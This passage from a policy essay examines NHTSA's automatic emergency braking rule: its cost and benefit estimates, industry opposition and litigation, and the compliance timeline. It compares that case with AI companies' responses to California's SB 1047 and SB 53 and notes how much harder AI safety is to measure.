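NHTSA estimated that the rule would save at least 360 lives and prevent at least 24,000 injuries a year. It put the cost at $354 million a year, or about $23 a vehicle, assuming most cars already had the hardware and needed only better software. It estimated net benefits of $5.8 billion to $7.3 billion a year.

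The industry thought the agency had badly underestimated the difficulty. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, which represents most large carmakers in the United States, said avoiding all contact at such speeds was practically impossible with available technology. It warned that cars would brake earlier than other drivers expected and might be hit from behind. It preferred a rule closer to the European standard, which allows the brakes to sometimes soften a crash rather than prevent it.

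The companies' objection on cost would make the rule a bad one only if NHTSA's cost estimate were far too low. Even the low end of the agency's range of benefits would cover costs of roughly $400 a vehicle, about 17 times its estimate. The companies had a better case on feasibility, since only one of the cars that the agency tested, a Toyota Corolla hybrid, already met all the requirements for avoiding other vehicles.

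In November 2024, NHTSA rejected most of the industry's requests for changes, and in January 2025 the alliance sued in a federal appeals court in Washington. The Trump administration took office days later and postponed the November amendments so it could review them. Most carmakers have until September 2029 to comply with the rule as issued, so it has not yet forced any of them to change a car.

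By 2024, all the companies that had made the promise already fitted automatic brakes, so a law that merely repeated it would have cost them very little and shifted almost no cost from one to another. The actual rule required more than nearly all of them were doing, and their trade association challenged it in court. Toyota belongs to the association, although its Corolla was the car that passed. If Toyota had mainly wanted to raise its rivals' costs, it had an obvious chance to support the rule. But its other models may not have passed, and the association's lawsuit doesn't show what each member wanted.

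OpenAI, Google and Meta responded in much the same way to SB 1047, opposing it even though they already tested their models. In both industries, already having a practice did not make companies welcome a law that required a better version of it and let someone else judge whether they had achieved it.

The comparison with AI is weakest on measurement. An engineer can drive a car at a dummy a hundred times and count the collisions, and decades of crash records help estimate how many lives better brakes would save. Nobody can test in that way whether a model would help start an epidemic, so an AI regulator would have much less evidence to defend a demanding standard in court.

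Unlike the cost of most AI tests, the cost of better brakes also rises with every car sold, so carmakers can pass much of it on to buyers, who get a safer car for the money. Carmakers had more than five years to comply. SB 53 took effect about three months after Governor Newsom signed it, which was reasonable for a law that mostly required documents. A law requiring a safeguard nobody had built would need to allow more time, but in five years the models it was written for would be long out of date.
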